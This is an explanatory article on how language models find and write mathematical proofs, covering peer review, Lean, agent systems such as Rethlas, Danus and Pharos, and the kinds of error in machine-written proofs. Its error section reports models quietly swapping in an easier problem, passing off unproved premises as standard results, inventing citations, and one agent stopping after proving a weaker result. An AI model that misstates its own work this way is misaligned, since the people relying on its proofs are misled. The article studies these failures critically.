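# Language Models and Mathematical Proof: Errors, Checking and Disclosure

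## How mathematical proofs are checked, and where language models came in

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows why a statement must be true, starting from axioms and results that mathematicians already accept. Proofs are the main product of research in pure mathematics and in theoretical computer science, which studies what algorithms can and cannot do. Since 2025, researchers in both fields have increasingly used language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find proofs, write them up and look for mistakes in them. Some proofs are now made public with almost no text written by a human. Mathematicians therefore have to decide when to believe such a proof and who should spend time checking it, using customs that developed around human authors.

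### Informal and formal proof

Nearly every proof in a journal is an informal proof, which means a proof in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. An informal proof needs two lines:

> Let m and n be even, so that m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b.
> Then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is even.

The argument is informal but complete for anyone who knows how brackets work, and citing the distributive law would add nothing. Research papers leave far more for the reader to fill in. The sociologist Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, points out that authors omit routine steps on purpose, because a proof with every step would be too long for anyone to take in. But what counts as routine depends on the reader, and a step that the author thought too obvious to write down can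 contain a serious error. Mathematicians use the word "gap" for a step that an author asserts without justification, whether or not the step turns out to be true.

A formal proof puts the argument into a computer language with rules so strict that a program can check every step. In Lean, the language that mathematicians use most for this purpose, the same theorem looks like this:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
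  obtain ⟨a, rfl⟩ := hm; obtain ⟨b, rfl⟩ := hn; exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The top line is the statement that, given natural numbers m and n, a proof `hm` that m is even and a proof `hn` that n is even, the sum m + n is even. The line below it is the proof. Lean defines an even number as one of the form a + a, so the proof gets such an a for m and a corresponding b for n, then gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n. The command `omega` calls a procedure that does the remaining arithmetic. The proof leaves no step for the reader to fill in. However, formal proofs of serious theorems are very long, and people can barely read them.

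### Checking before language models

The first person to check a proof is its author. Greiffenhagen conducted 95 interviews, 87 of them with editors of mathematics journals, and collected about 100 technical referee reports. All the interviewees placed the main responsibility for correctness on the author, who knows the argument better than anyone else. One put the author's responsibility at 100% and the referee's at 85%. A few complained of younger mathematicians who hesitate to build on their own theorem until a journal has accepted it. These editors thought authors should vouch for a result themselves before expecting a referee to do so.

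Colleagues usually see the work next, through seminar talks and a preprint on arXiv, a public server whose moderators screen papers but do not referee them. Journal publication typically comes more than a year after the preprint, so other specialists often read and use a result well before a referee has finished checking it. Talks do not reliably catch errors. Nick Katz attended a lecture course in which Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's last theorem, and missed a fundamental flaw in it. The flaw came to light only later, when Katz was refereeing the proof and emailed Wiles a long series of questions, one of which Wiles could not answer. Wiles eventually repaired the proof.

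A journal editor usually asks a single referee to check a paper's correctness, because reading a proof takes so much work that most editors think it wasteful to have two people do it. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said a referee spends eight to ten hours on a paper on average, though some had spent fifty or more on one. Experienced referees look for the place where the argument is most likely to fail instead of reading line by line. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because "this is where the action has to be". Referees skip what looks plausible, and they often read an established author less closely than a newcomer. They seldom find a mistake that invalidates a theorem. Far more often, they get stuck at a gap in the proof and write to the author, who usually fills it but occasionally withdraws the paper.

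Journal editors know that refereeing is only a partial check. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010), Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove sent a questionnaire to 27 journal editors and received 13 replies. Eleven editors answered a question about how much a referee should check. Six said all the proofs in detail, and five said some of them. One of the six added that, realistically, checking some of them would be enough. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The sample is tiny and these estimates are guesses, but Greiffenhagen's much larger set of interviews also suggests that checking is partial.

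In theoretical computer science, the top conferences outrank many journals. The best known are the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) and the IEEE Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS). A programme committee selects the papers. Each paper typically goes to three or four members, who have three or four weeks to write a report or get one from an outside reader. According to Geist and colleagues, whose account draws on Löwe's own service on such committees, conferences prefer referees to check the mathematics but accept reports that contain the sentence "I did not check the details".

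Selective reading is part of the official rules. In 2003 STOC told authors to submit a ten-page abstract and said that the committee would read any appendix at its discretion. FOCS applied the same rule in 2010 to everything beyond the first ten pages. By 2025 STOC's *Call for Papers* required proofs that would let a reader fully verify the main claims, but the committee still promised to read only the first ten pages. STOC has raised the number to twelve for 2027. Workload explains much of this. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the 2027 committee has 99 members, and there were about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. At three reports per paper, that is roughly 24 reports per member.

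Some evidence suggests that refereeing is more consistent in mathematics and theoretical computer science than elsewhere. Geist and colleagues measured how often two referees of the same paper agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One mathematics conference scored 0.78 and seven theoretical computer science conferences scored between 0.20 and 0.56, compared with an average of 0.13 for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences. But the scores compare only recommendations to accept or reject, so two referees who both skipped the same faulty lemma and recommended acceptance would count as agreeing.

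Some errors have always got past checking. In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a catalogue of about 500 mistakes by 330 mathematicians. Greiffenhagen's editors believed that serious errors in print are rare, and that someone eventually finds the important ones, usually while trying to use the result. That person is often the author. A mistake in a paper that nobody uses may remain uncorrected.

Reuse is a slow safeguard, because mathematicians also cite theorems whose proofs they have not read. Frederick Almgren's proof of a fundamental result in geometry ran to 1,728 pages in preprint. Thomas Hales, whom Geist and colleagues quote, thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and the editors were reason enough to cite it. From 1993, several groups studied a paper by Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, in seminars and used it in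 their research, but none of them noticed that it contained a mistake. Voevodsky, who published a corrected argument in 2006, said that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be right. He warned in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2015) of "an accumulation of mistakes", since a flaw in one proof passes to every proof that relies on it.

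All of these habits assume that at least the author has understood the argument. A referee who skips the plausible parts trusts that a competent person has already worked through them. The STOC committee changed its rules for 2027 because AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without that understanding.

### Language models, agents and Lean

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes the model as a function

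p_θ : V^Fin → Δ(V),

where V is the set of all tokens, V^Fin the set of finite sequences of tokens, and Δ(V) the set of probability distributions over V. Given the text so far, the function assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts so that the predictions improve. This procedure has no separate step that tests a sentence for truth, and a model can produce "it is easy to see that" in front of a false claim as fluently as in front of a true one. The predictions have nevertheless become good enough to yield correct and original proofs. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, all of them experienced in formal proof, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally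 and informally".

An agent is a language model together with the software around it, called the harness. The model only reads and writes text. When its output requests a tool, such as a literature search or a calculation, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, but work on a research problem may last for days and produce far more. The harness therefore has to store lemmas and failed attempts, and select which of them to include in the model's input at each step. Several agents can share a job, with one writing a proof and another checking it.

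Lean is a proof assistant. People or models write definitions, statements and proofs in its language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the proofs. Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that the Lean community maintains and human reviewers have examined. According to Liu, it covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a substantial amount of graduate mathematics. The kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the statement in the code. Somebody has to check the statement match separately, meaning whether that statement is the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

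For a long time, few mathematicians used Lean and similar proof assistants because translating proofs into formal code took so much work. In 2015, Quanta Magazine reported that many mathematicians thought it not worth the effort. Language models have reduced that effort. Avigad and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. They doubt that this code has much lasting value, since nobody seriously questioned the theorem and few people will want to build on the code. They hope for a way of working in which models write formal proofs as they go and Lean rejects bad reasoning before it spreads.

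### A precedent: the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had already argued once about a proof that no person could check. By the four-colour theorem, any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found an error. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, gave a correct proof. They reduced the problem to a large but finite number of cases and had a computer check them, using thousands of calculations that nobody could repeat by hand.

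The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and verify it. By that standard, Appel and Haken had not produced a proof in the traditional sense. The standard is awkward for this theorem because Kempe's argument met it and was still wrong. Most mathematicians eventually accepted Appel and Haken's proof, although some reservations remain. Georges Gonthier later led a project that formalized the theorem in Rocq, another proof assistant, so accepting the theorem no longer requires trusting the programs that Appel and Haken used.

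The 1976 precedent is only a partial guide to machine-written proofs. Liu stresses that the computer contributed no ideas but carried out a strategy devised by people, faster than they could. A sceptic could read and criticize the strategy and had to trust the computer only for the casework. A language model may supply the strategy as well, so a proof can be published before any human has followed its main idea. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, appeared as some 17 million lines of Lean code with a short explanatory note.

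### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Language models first drew wide attention from mathematicians through the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. Liu explains that contests are an easier target than research because the syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution, and models can train on a large archive of past problems. A research problem may have no solution within reach of existing methods. A technique that settled one question often fails on the next, and a wrong lemma early in a long proof wastes all the work built on it. Models took sixteen months to get from contest problems to some of the best-known open questions in mathematics. Most of the dates below come from Liu's notes.

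- July 2025: An experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six olympiad problems, a gold-medal score.
- January 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of the problems that Paul Erdős had posed, although some of them turned out to have solutions in the literature already.
- February 2026: Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, solved four open Erdős problems on its own in a study of 700.
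- February 2026: In the First Proof experiment, AI systems attempted ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians had taken from their current research.
- May 2026: An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart.
- July 2026: Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture about when polynomial maps are invertible, settling it in every dimension from three upwards.
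- 1 August 2026: OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs.
- 10 August 2026: Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey it.
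- 23 August 2026: Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript by Claude that answers a question of Heinz Hopf from 1947 by constructing a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, and Boris Alexeev then formalized the proof in Lean.
- September 2026: OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid.
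- October 2026: OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with no human authors.
- 20 November 2026: Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force, together with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines but without the numerical part of the argument.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the formal statement and the proof are correct.

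## How a language model produces a research proof

People use the phrase "AI mathematics" for several kinds of work. Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude, while OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have no human author. People also use the phrase when a model only searches the literature. These cases differ in how much of the argument the model supplies and in what a person still has to do.

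### What the model does and what the person does

The model's smallest role is to search the literature. The theorem a mathematician needs may be known by another name in another field, which makes it hard to find by keyword. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Matlas, a search engine that takes a mathematical statement and returns others with a similar meaning. Its current version covers 8.51 million statements from about 435,000 papers and more than 1,900 textbooks. The mathematician still has to open the source and check that the theorem applies.

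A model can also test a conjecture on examples. Ju and colleagues describe a case from p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of number theory, in which their agent Rethlas worked on a statement that mathematicians had proposed and suspected was true. Rethlas proved it, showed that one assumption was unnecessary, and built a counterexample for when another assumption fails. The mathematicians decided which statement was worth testing and what the answers meant for the theory.

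A mathematician often already has a plan for a proof and asks the model to prove one missing lemma. The ten problems in the First Proof experiment were of this kind. The mathematician has to state the lemma exactly, then check that the model proved that lemma and not a similar one. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports on an agent that attempted 33 problems at about $213 each. Thirty of the problems came from researchers, mainly at ETH Zurich. Two of the agent's outputs correctly solved easier problems than the ones the researchers had posed.

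In a larger role, the model drafts the whole proof while an expert watches and steers. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) records the human input for six research problems given to a system of the same name. (The first author is Jihao Liu. Shurui Liu, who wrote the *Notes*, is a co-author and also helped build Rethlas and a later system called Pharos.) One problem was a conjecture of Shokurov's about foliations, which divide a space into lower-dimensional leaves. Danus split the problem into five classes and solved three of them by a method the experts had not expected. It got stuck on the other two until an expert suggested a technique he and others had recently developed. The experts then asked for a stronger theorem and gave hints, and Danus proved that too.

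Finally, a model can work alone. The Matryoshka numbers, which come from the combinatorics of mathematical physics, start with a₁ = 1 and continue with

aₙ = Σ (k + 1) aₖ aₙ₋ₖ, where k runs from 1 to n − 1.

Someone had conjectured from numerical evidence that aₙ grows like c · n! · n⁴, where c is a constant of about 0.0054283. Danus proved the conjecture in about ninety minutes without any mathematical hints, and also proved bounds that determine c to within a billionth. However, people chose the problem, checked every proof in the finished manuscript and adjusted its notation.

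*Bolzano* (2026) uses "autonomy" in the same restricted sense, to mean generating an argument after humans have prepared the problem. In a later, larger run, language models also extracted the problems, 1,600 in all, from arXiv papers. The system flagged 250 of its outputs as promising. People then judged whether each one was correct and answered the original question, and they counted 90 problems as solved.

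### The generate-and-verify loop

An agent that works alone needs a way to tell a good proof from a bad one. Asking a model to check its own work helps only a little, according to Liu and colleagues, so most research systems assign writing and checking to separate agents. Google DeepMind's Aletheia does this and adds a third agent for revisions. The open-source system Rethlas has only a generator and a verifier, and its loop runs as follows.

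1. A mathematician writes the problem into a file. Liu recommends the wording "prove or disprove" whenever the statement might be false.
2. The generator works on the problem with the help of "skills", short written instructions that describe the habits of mathematicians. One is to try a simple example, another to look for a counterexample, another to ask what several failed attempts have in common. The generator picks a skill to suit the state of the problem and saves what it learns in a memory file. Rethlas blocks literature search in odd-numbered rounds and allows it in even-numbered ones, so that the generator does not lean on published ideas all the time.
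3. The generator writes a "blueprint", a series of lemmas with proofs that ends in the main theorem, worded exactly as the mathematician posed it.
4. The verifier reads the blueprint and its references. It checks each deduction, looks up each cited theorem, and asks whether an assumption that the proof never uses is really superfluous or points to a missing argument. Its report lists critical errors, gaps and possible repairs.
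5. If the report lists any error or gap, the generator revises the blueprint and submits it again. The loop ends when the report lists none.

The generator keeps its memory between rounds, so it can build on partial results and avoid dead ends. The verifier starts afresh each round and never sees how the generator arrived at the proof, so persuasive but wrong reasoning can reach the verifier only through the blueprint.

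Ju and colleagues trace one run from start to finish. In 2014 D. D. Anderson asked a question about Noetherian local rings, a standard class of rings in algebra with a single maximal ideal m. Such a ring is quasi-complete if, for every decreasing sequence of ideals A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … and every whole number k ≥ 1, some member of the sequence satisfies

Aₛ ⊆ (⋂ Aₙ) + mᵏ.

It is weakly quasi-complete if this holds for sequences whose intersection is zero. Anderson asked whether weak quasi-completeness implies quasi-completeness.

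The generator searched the literature and found an easier target, a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete. Such a ring would answer the question negatively, because every quotient of a quasi-complete ring is quasi-complete. The generator made three plans, two of which failed. While working on them, it found a theorem by Jensen about which rings can be completions of certain smaller rings. It applied the theorem to ℂx, y, z/(x² − yz), which met all the conditions and led to the counterexample. The run took about 45 minutes. Much of the achievement was finding Jensen's theorem, which has no obvious connection with the question. A companion agent called Archon later formalized the proof in Lean and filled small gaps that the verifier had accepted.

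### Danus: many workers and one graph of facts

Rethlas works on one line of argument at a time. It stores all its progress in a single document, which the generator must reread every round and which two agents cannot safely edit at once. Running ten copies of the loop would therefore produce ten separate drafts instead of one longer proof.

Danus replaces the document with a graph. Each node is a "fact", meaning a statement with a proof that the verifier has accepted, and each arrow shows that one fact's proof relies on another fact. Three to nine workers, each a Rethlas generator, try to prove new facts in parallel. A worker looks up only the statements it needs, so it has little to read even when the graph is huge. If a fact turns out to be wrong, Danus deletes it along with everything that depends on it. Plans, examples and failed attempts go into a separate memory, which all agents can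 read but whose contents do not count as established.

A main agent decides on the strategy, assigns the workers and moves them between approaches. It has no tool for submitting facts, so it cannot put unchecked mathematics into the graph. The search ends when the main agent finds the target theorem, or its refutation, among the facts.

The main agent then writes a paper from the graph, which can introduce new errors. A readable paper has to compress several facts into a paragraph, and the compressed version can be wrong even if every fact is right. In one of the six cases, the first draft garbled a key lemma whose proof in the graph was sound. Danus therefore sends the finished draft back through the verifier, which rejected it in that case.

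The developers compared the two systems on a problem about matroids, which are combinatorial structures that generalize linear independence. Rethlas failed in three runs. Danus, using the same worker and verifier models, solved the problem in about five days and accumulated 3,157 facts, some at the end of chains 54 facts long. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how Danus organizes the models. That is probably part of the reason, but seven workers running for days also use far more computation than a single loop, which Liu says typically runs for one to five hours. Danus also stopped too early, after proving a weaker version of the required result, and resumed only after human experts noticed.

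### Why a weak verifier ruins a long run

A worker in Danus uses existing facts without proving them again. This saves a lot of work, but the proof of a theorem that rests on hundreds of facts then holds only if all of them are correct. Liu and colleagues call the verifier's precision "the load-bearing assumption of the architecture".

A rough calculation shows how demanding this assumption is. Suppose that a quarter of all submitted proofs are invalid, and that the verifier rejects 90% of the invalid proofs and none of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 submissions it accepts 750 valid proofs and 25 invalid ones, so about 3.2% of the accepted facts have an invalid proof. If errors are independent, the n facts behind a theorem all have valid proofs with probability 0.968ⁿ. This is about 30% for the 37 facts behind the Matryoshka theorem. It is less than one in a billion for the matroid theorem,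 which rests on 664 facts by the count in *Danus* (Liu's *Notes* give 499). For a 50% chance that all 664 proofs are valid, at most about one accepted fact in a thousand could have an invalid proof.

The real situation is better in that many bad proofs are of true statements and can be repaired. But it is worse in that workers choose facts for their usefulness, and a false lemma may be more useful than a true one because it can prove false statements, so the search can drift towards its own mistakes. Liu compares the effect to a denial-of-service attack, with false lemmas piling up in the graph until the run is worthless.

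The developers report that their verifier almost never accepted a flawed proof. The known exceptions include a definition that Danus took from an erroneous reference, which led to the removal of 23 facts, and a lemma in the matroid paper that was true but lacked a valid argument. Human experts found both while reading finished manuscripts. The manuscripts omit most of the facts in the graph, so the experts' reading provides little evidence about how many of the omitted facts were wrong. Liu lists occasional wrong acceptances as a limitation of Danus and as the reason for building OSVerify, a stricter verifier.

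### Pharos: competing routes and larger facts

Pharos, the successor to Danus, dates from September 2026. Danus gave its workers tasks of about ten minutes each, which became a handicap with a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. A Pharos worker spends one to two hours on each fact. With larger facts, the final proof has fewer steps, but each step is longer and so harder to check.

The main agent also had to keep track of more and longer lines of work, so Pharos has a "route board", a file that lists every approach to the problem, its current state and what to try next. The main agent starts with techniques already used on the problem in the literature. It then compares the routes' progress, stops those that have stalled and opens new ones. Helper agents read papers and scout possible routes, but nothing in their reports can enter a proof.

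The best-documented run produced a new proof of a known theorem, the Miyaoka–Mori criterion. The theorem is about a curve C inside a smooth space X defined by polynomial equations. If the number −K_X · C is positive, then each point of C lies on a rational curve, meaning a curve that a single parameter can trace out. The classical proof uses number systems in which some prime number equals zero. Guo and Xie (2026), in *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle*, wanted to avoid those systems. Liu notes that the new argument also reproves the Hartshorne conjecture, which Shigefumi Mori had settled in 1979.

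The core of the argument is short. Consider a moving point whose coordinates are polynomials in a parameter t, and require it to satisfy the equations of X only approximately, up to order k in t. Pharos showed that such approximate paths exist in which all the high-order coefficients vanish, provided that

d · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) > 2(n + 1)δa.

Here n is the dimension of X, a is the degree of the curve, and δ is the highest degree among the equations of X. The sum on the left grows without limit, so a large enough k always works. The path that remains has degree less than k/δ. Substituting it into an equation of X gives a polynomial in t of degree less than k. But this polynomial vanishes up to order k, so it is zero, and the approximate path lies exactly in X.

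Pharos took 19 hours and 57 minutes to find this proof. Its seven workers explored seven routes and thirty sub-routes, and the log contains 382 verification records, 97 of them rejections. At the end the graph held 273 accepted facts, and the final proof used four of them. Pharos had two of the four after 5 hours and 42 minutes, and together they showed how to get the rational curves given suitable polynomial paths. Proving that such paths exist took another fourteen hours, and Pharos combined the results eleven minutes later.

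The remaining 269 facts do not appear in the paper. The developers argue that these facts were still useful, because the main agent used the failed routes to decide which new ones to open. The record gives this some support, since three sub-routes tested the decisive idea on special cases before another proved it in general. The developers also report that GPT-6 Astra Pro, used through its ordinary web interface, had not solved the problem after many rounds of expert guidance. No outside group has repeated the comparison.

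Guo and Xie had meant to give Pharos archives of their failed approaches, but somebody forgot to include the files, so the run was unaided. About nineteen hours in, the two mathematicians read a progress report full of those approaches and suggested stopping. The Pharos team let the run continue because it still listed a promising direction, and the system produced the proof an hour later.

The team then ran Pharos again with the experts' suggestions. This time it needed 11 hours and 38 minutes and 118 facts to find essentially the same proof. The proof used none of the suggested directions. Pharos tried them first and found counterexamples within an hour. This exposed the real difficulty much sooner, which plausibly explains the time saved. However, the team did only one run of each kind, and two runs without hints might also have differed by several hours.

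### What "produced by AI" means

*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes a project on Banach spaces, which are typically infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length. The project used a much simpler set-up of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and ordinary coding agents that could read and write files. The paper presents proofs for five problems that people had chosen for their difficulty, two from Tomasz Kania, two from Kevin Beanland and one from Antonio Acuaviva.

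One of Kania's problems was whether every infinite-dimensional complex normed space contains an infinite sequence of unit vectors x₁, x₂, … with

‖xₙ − θxₘ‖ ≥ 1 + ε

for some fixed ε > 0, for all n ≠ m and all complex numbers θ of absolute value 1. The model produced two different proofs that the answer is yes. The paper contains only one of them, because the authors had not checked the other closely enough.

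No mathematician supplied lemmas during the search. The human work was choosing the problems beforehand and, afterward, deciding which outputs to pursue, checking the mathematics and the references, and rewriting the text. For four of the five problems, the raw output was essentially correct. The authors corrected details such as a misattributed theorem and supplied arguments for steps described as "immediate" in the output.

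The fifth problem was whether, whenever the function space L_p(L₁) is split into two complementary parts, one of the parts is isomorphic to the whole space. The model's output had the right structure and most of the technical detail, but it only sketched some parts and used terms before defining them. The authors do not regard it as a complete proof. They reorganized it and worked out the sketched parts, and their version is about fifty pages long.

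Whether AI "produced" these proofs depends first on where the arguments came from. Human selection hardly affects the answer, because picking one output out of a thousand conveys about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, which is far too little to specify a proof. People can contribute more by steering the model, since every hint can carry mathematical content, but neither the main Pharos run nor the Banach space searches received such hints. The central construction in Guo and Xie's paper therefore came from Pharos, and the main arguments for four of the Banach space problems came from ChatGPT. For the fifth, ChatGPT supplied the plan and most of the material, and people turned them into a proof.

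These successes do not show how often the model fails, because experts chose which outputs to publish. Acuaviva and Acuaviva warn against treating their results as a measure of reliability. *Bolzano*'s count of 90 solutions from 1,600 problems is more informative because it includes the failed attempts.

Mathematicians who edit a model's proof can also add new mathematics. Guo and Xie set out to "understand, rewrite, expand, and develop" what Pharos had found, and they take full responsibility for the main text. The last two sections of their paper go beyond the four facts that Pharos used. Liu describes a clearer case from his work with Ronnie Cheng. Rethlas took about five hours to find a counterexample to a conjecture that certain polynomials attached to matroids have only real roots. It did what the prompt asked and stopped. Cheng and Liu then worked out why the counterexample succeeded,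 turned it into a general method, and used that method to refute a second conjecture, which they had never given to the agent.

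## Kinds of error in machine-written proofs

Mathematicians who edit machine-written proofs have had to correct misattributed theorems, supply arguments for steps labelled as immediate, and reject sound solutions to problems other than the one posed. These faults range from those that take up a minute of a referee's time to those that leave the theorem without a proof.

### Five kinds of fault

A short proof from elementary number theory can illustrate the main kinds of error. The theorem is that infinitely many prime numbers leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do.

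> Take any finite list p₁, …, pₖ of such primes and let N = 4p₁⋯pₖ − 1. Then N leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. The prime factors of N are odd, so each leaves remainder 1 or 3. They cannot all leave remainder 1, because a product of such numbers also leaves remainder 1. So N has a prime factor q that leaves remainder 3. Every prime on the list divides N + 1, so none of them divides N. Therefore q is missing from the list.

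A harmless slip is a mistake that a competent reader can correct without rethinking the argument. If the author types N = 4p₁⋯pₖ + 1 in the first line but uses the minus sign everywhere else, the proof still works.

The proof would have a gap if it stated only that N "clearly" has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. The claim is true, but it is the main idea of the proof, and the reader would have to work out why it holds. Until someone fills a gap, nobody knows whether the missing argument is two lines long or the claim is false.

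A fatal error leaves the theorem unproved unless someone changes the argument in substance. Suppose an author tries to prove the same theorem for remainder 1 by replacing the minus sign with a plus. Now N leaves remainder 1, and the proof needs one of its prime factors to do so too. But if the list contains only 5, then N = 21 = 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3. The same plus sign would be only a slip in the proof for remainder 3, but it is fatal here. The theorem is still true, and it can be proved by using (2p₁⋯pₖ)² + 1 instead, because every prime factor of that number leaves remainder 1.

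An author can also give a valid proof of the wrong statement. If Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes were presented as a proof of the remainder-3 theorem, every line would be correct, but the argument would not prove that theorem.

Finally, a correct proof may be wrongly presented as new. A paper would make this error if it announced the remainder-3 theorem as a discovery, because the theorem is a textbook exercise and Dirichlet proved a far more general result in 1837.

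Someone who reads only the proof may catch slips, gaps and fatal errors. The reader also needs the original question to notice that the proof answers a different one, and needs to know or search the literature to notice that the result is old. An automatic verifier given only the proof therefore cannot detect either of those last two faults, however good its logic is.

### Four patterns in the First Proof answers

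The First Proof experiment produced unusually good evidence about how models fail on research problems, because the mathematicians who contributed the ten problems also wrote post-mortems on the models' answers. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the failures in these post-mortems into four patterns. The models were GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, which predate the advances of summer 2026.

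Language models sometimes invent citations. Several answers to an algebraic topology question from Andrew Blumberg cited nonexistent lemmas by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and at least one seems to have relied on an imaginary paper. This kind of error is the easiest to check, at least in principle, because a reader can look for the lemma in the cited paper.

Another error is presenting an unproved premise as standard, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call "premise smuggling". Their main example is a question from Martin Hairer about the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. Hairer asked whether this measure is equivalent to the one produced by shifting every field by a fixed smooth function. Two measures are equivalent if they assign probability zero to the same events. These two are as far from equivalent as possible,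 since some event has probability one under the original measure and zero under the shifted one.

The model based its answer on the claim that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to a simpler one, the Gaussian free field, which it described as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The corresponding claim is true in two dimensions but false in three. A smooth shift turns the Gaussian free field into an equivalent measure, so the premise would imply that the answer to Hairer's question is yes. The deduction was valid, and the only error was the premise, which sounded like background knowledge.

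In the third pattern, the model silently changes the problem. Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain, a process that moves randomly between states, whose long-run distribution is defined by "interpolation" polynomials. To exclude trivial answers, she ruled out chains that use this distribution to set their transition rates. The model proposed a Metropolis–Hastings chain, a standard construction that does this. In other runs, it replaced the interpolation polynomials with their ordinary counterparts and so solved a problem whose solution was already known.

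The last pattern consists of local arguments that do not fit together globally. For example, one can assign each point on a short arc of a circle an angle that varies continuously. This fails on the whole circle because the angle has grown by 360 degrees by the time one returns to the start. Mohammed Abouzaid's question was about smoothing a surface with flat faces and corners in symplectic geometry. The model correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner, and applied a transformation to bring each neighbourhood into a standard position, but it never checked that these transformations agree where the neighbourhoods overlap. Abouzaid considers such gaps especially insidious because the proof looks complete.

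The boundaries between these patterns are loose. In answering a question from Paul Nelson, the model relied on a "standard Howe-vector existence result" that, according to Nelson, has never held. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee class this as related to invented citations, although the model named no paper and the claim would fit at least as well among the smuggled premises. They also count an answer to Daniel Spielman's question as a degenerate case of the local-to-global pattern, but it is simpler to call it a gap, since the model stated a correct bound and then only sketched a proof. The taxonomy is useful as a list of things to look for, but counts based on it would depend heavily on who sorted the errors.

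### An audit of eight proofs

A popular remedy for invented citations is to connect the model to a library of real papers, so that it can retrieve a lemma instead of making one up. To find out what problems this would leave unsolved, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast model, attempt the questions from Hairer, Nelson and Blumberg three times each. One run hit a usage limit, and the other eight produced incorrect proofs.

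A program extracted 22 citations from the proofs and searched for them on arXiv. It found matches for 16 and left six unresolved, five of them in answers to Blumberg's question. The audit did not confirm that any citation was invented, but a human reader found at least one essential claim with no justification in each of the eight proofs.

The audit also tested an automatic way of finding such claims. A second program searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "fundamental result", then asked a language model whether the argument depended on the sentence and left it unsupported. The model confirmed five passages, from four of the proofs, and the human reader agreed with all five. The other four proofs had no such phrase next to the faulty step. One expanded powers of a shifted field as if by ordinary algebra, although in Hairer's setting the shift introduces extra terms. Another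 applied a real theorem about integrals to a "twisted" integral that the theorem does not cover, even though the question was about the twist. To find this kind of fault, a checker has to compare the theorem's assumptions with the situation in the proof.

The audit is too small to show how common any of these faults are. It covers eight proofs by a weak model, all judged by one person. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also chose the three questions because they had been flagged in the post-mortems for invented citations or smuggled premises, which made smuggled premises likely to turn up. The citation search was lenient too. It counted a shared surname as a match, and it once matched a genuine reference to an unrelated paper on gravitational waves. Even a correct match would show only that the paper exists, not that it contains the cited theorem.

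Regardless of the sample, a program that checks references cannot catch a false claim that has no reference. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suspect that stronger models misapply real theorems more often than they make vague appeals to standard results, because they know more theorems. That is plausible, but eight proofs by one model are not enough to test it.

### Ten error types from 2025

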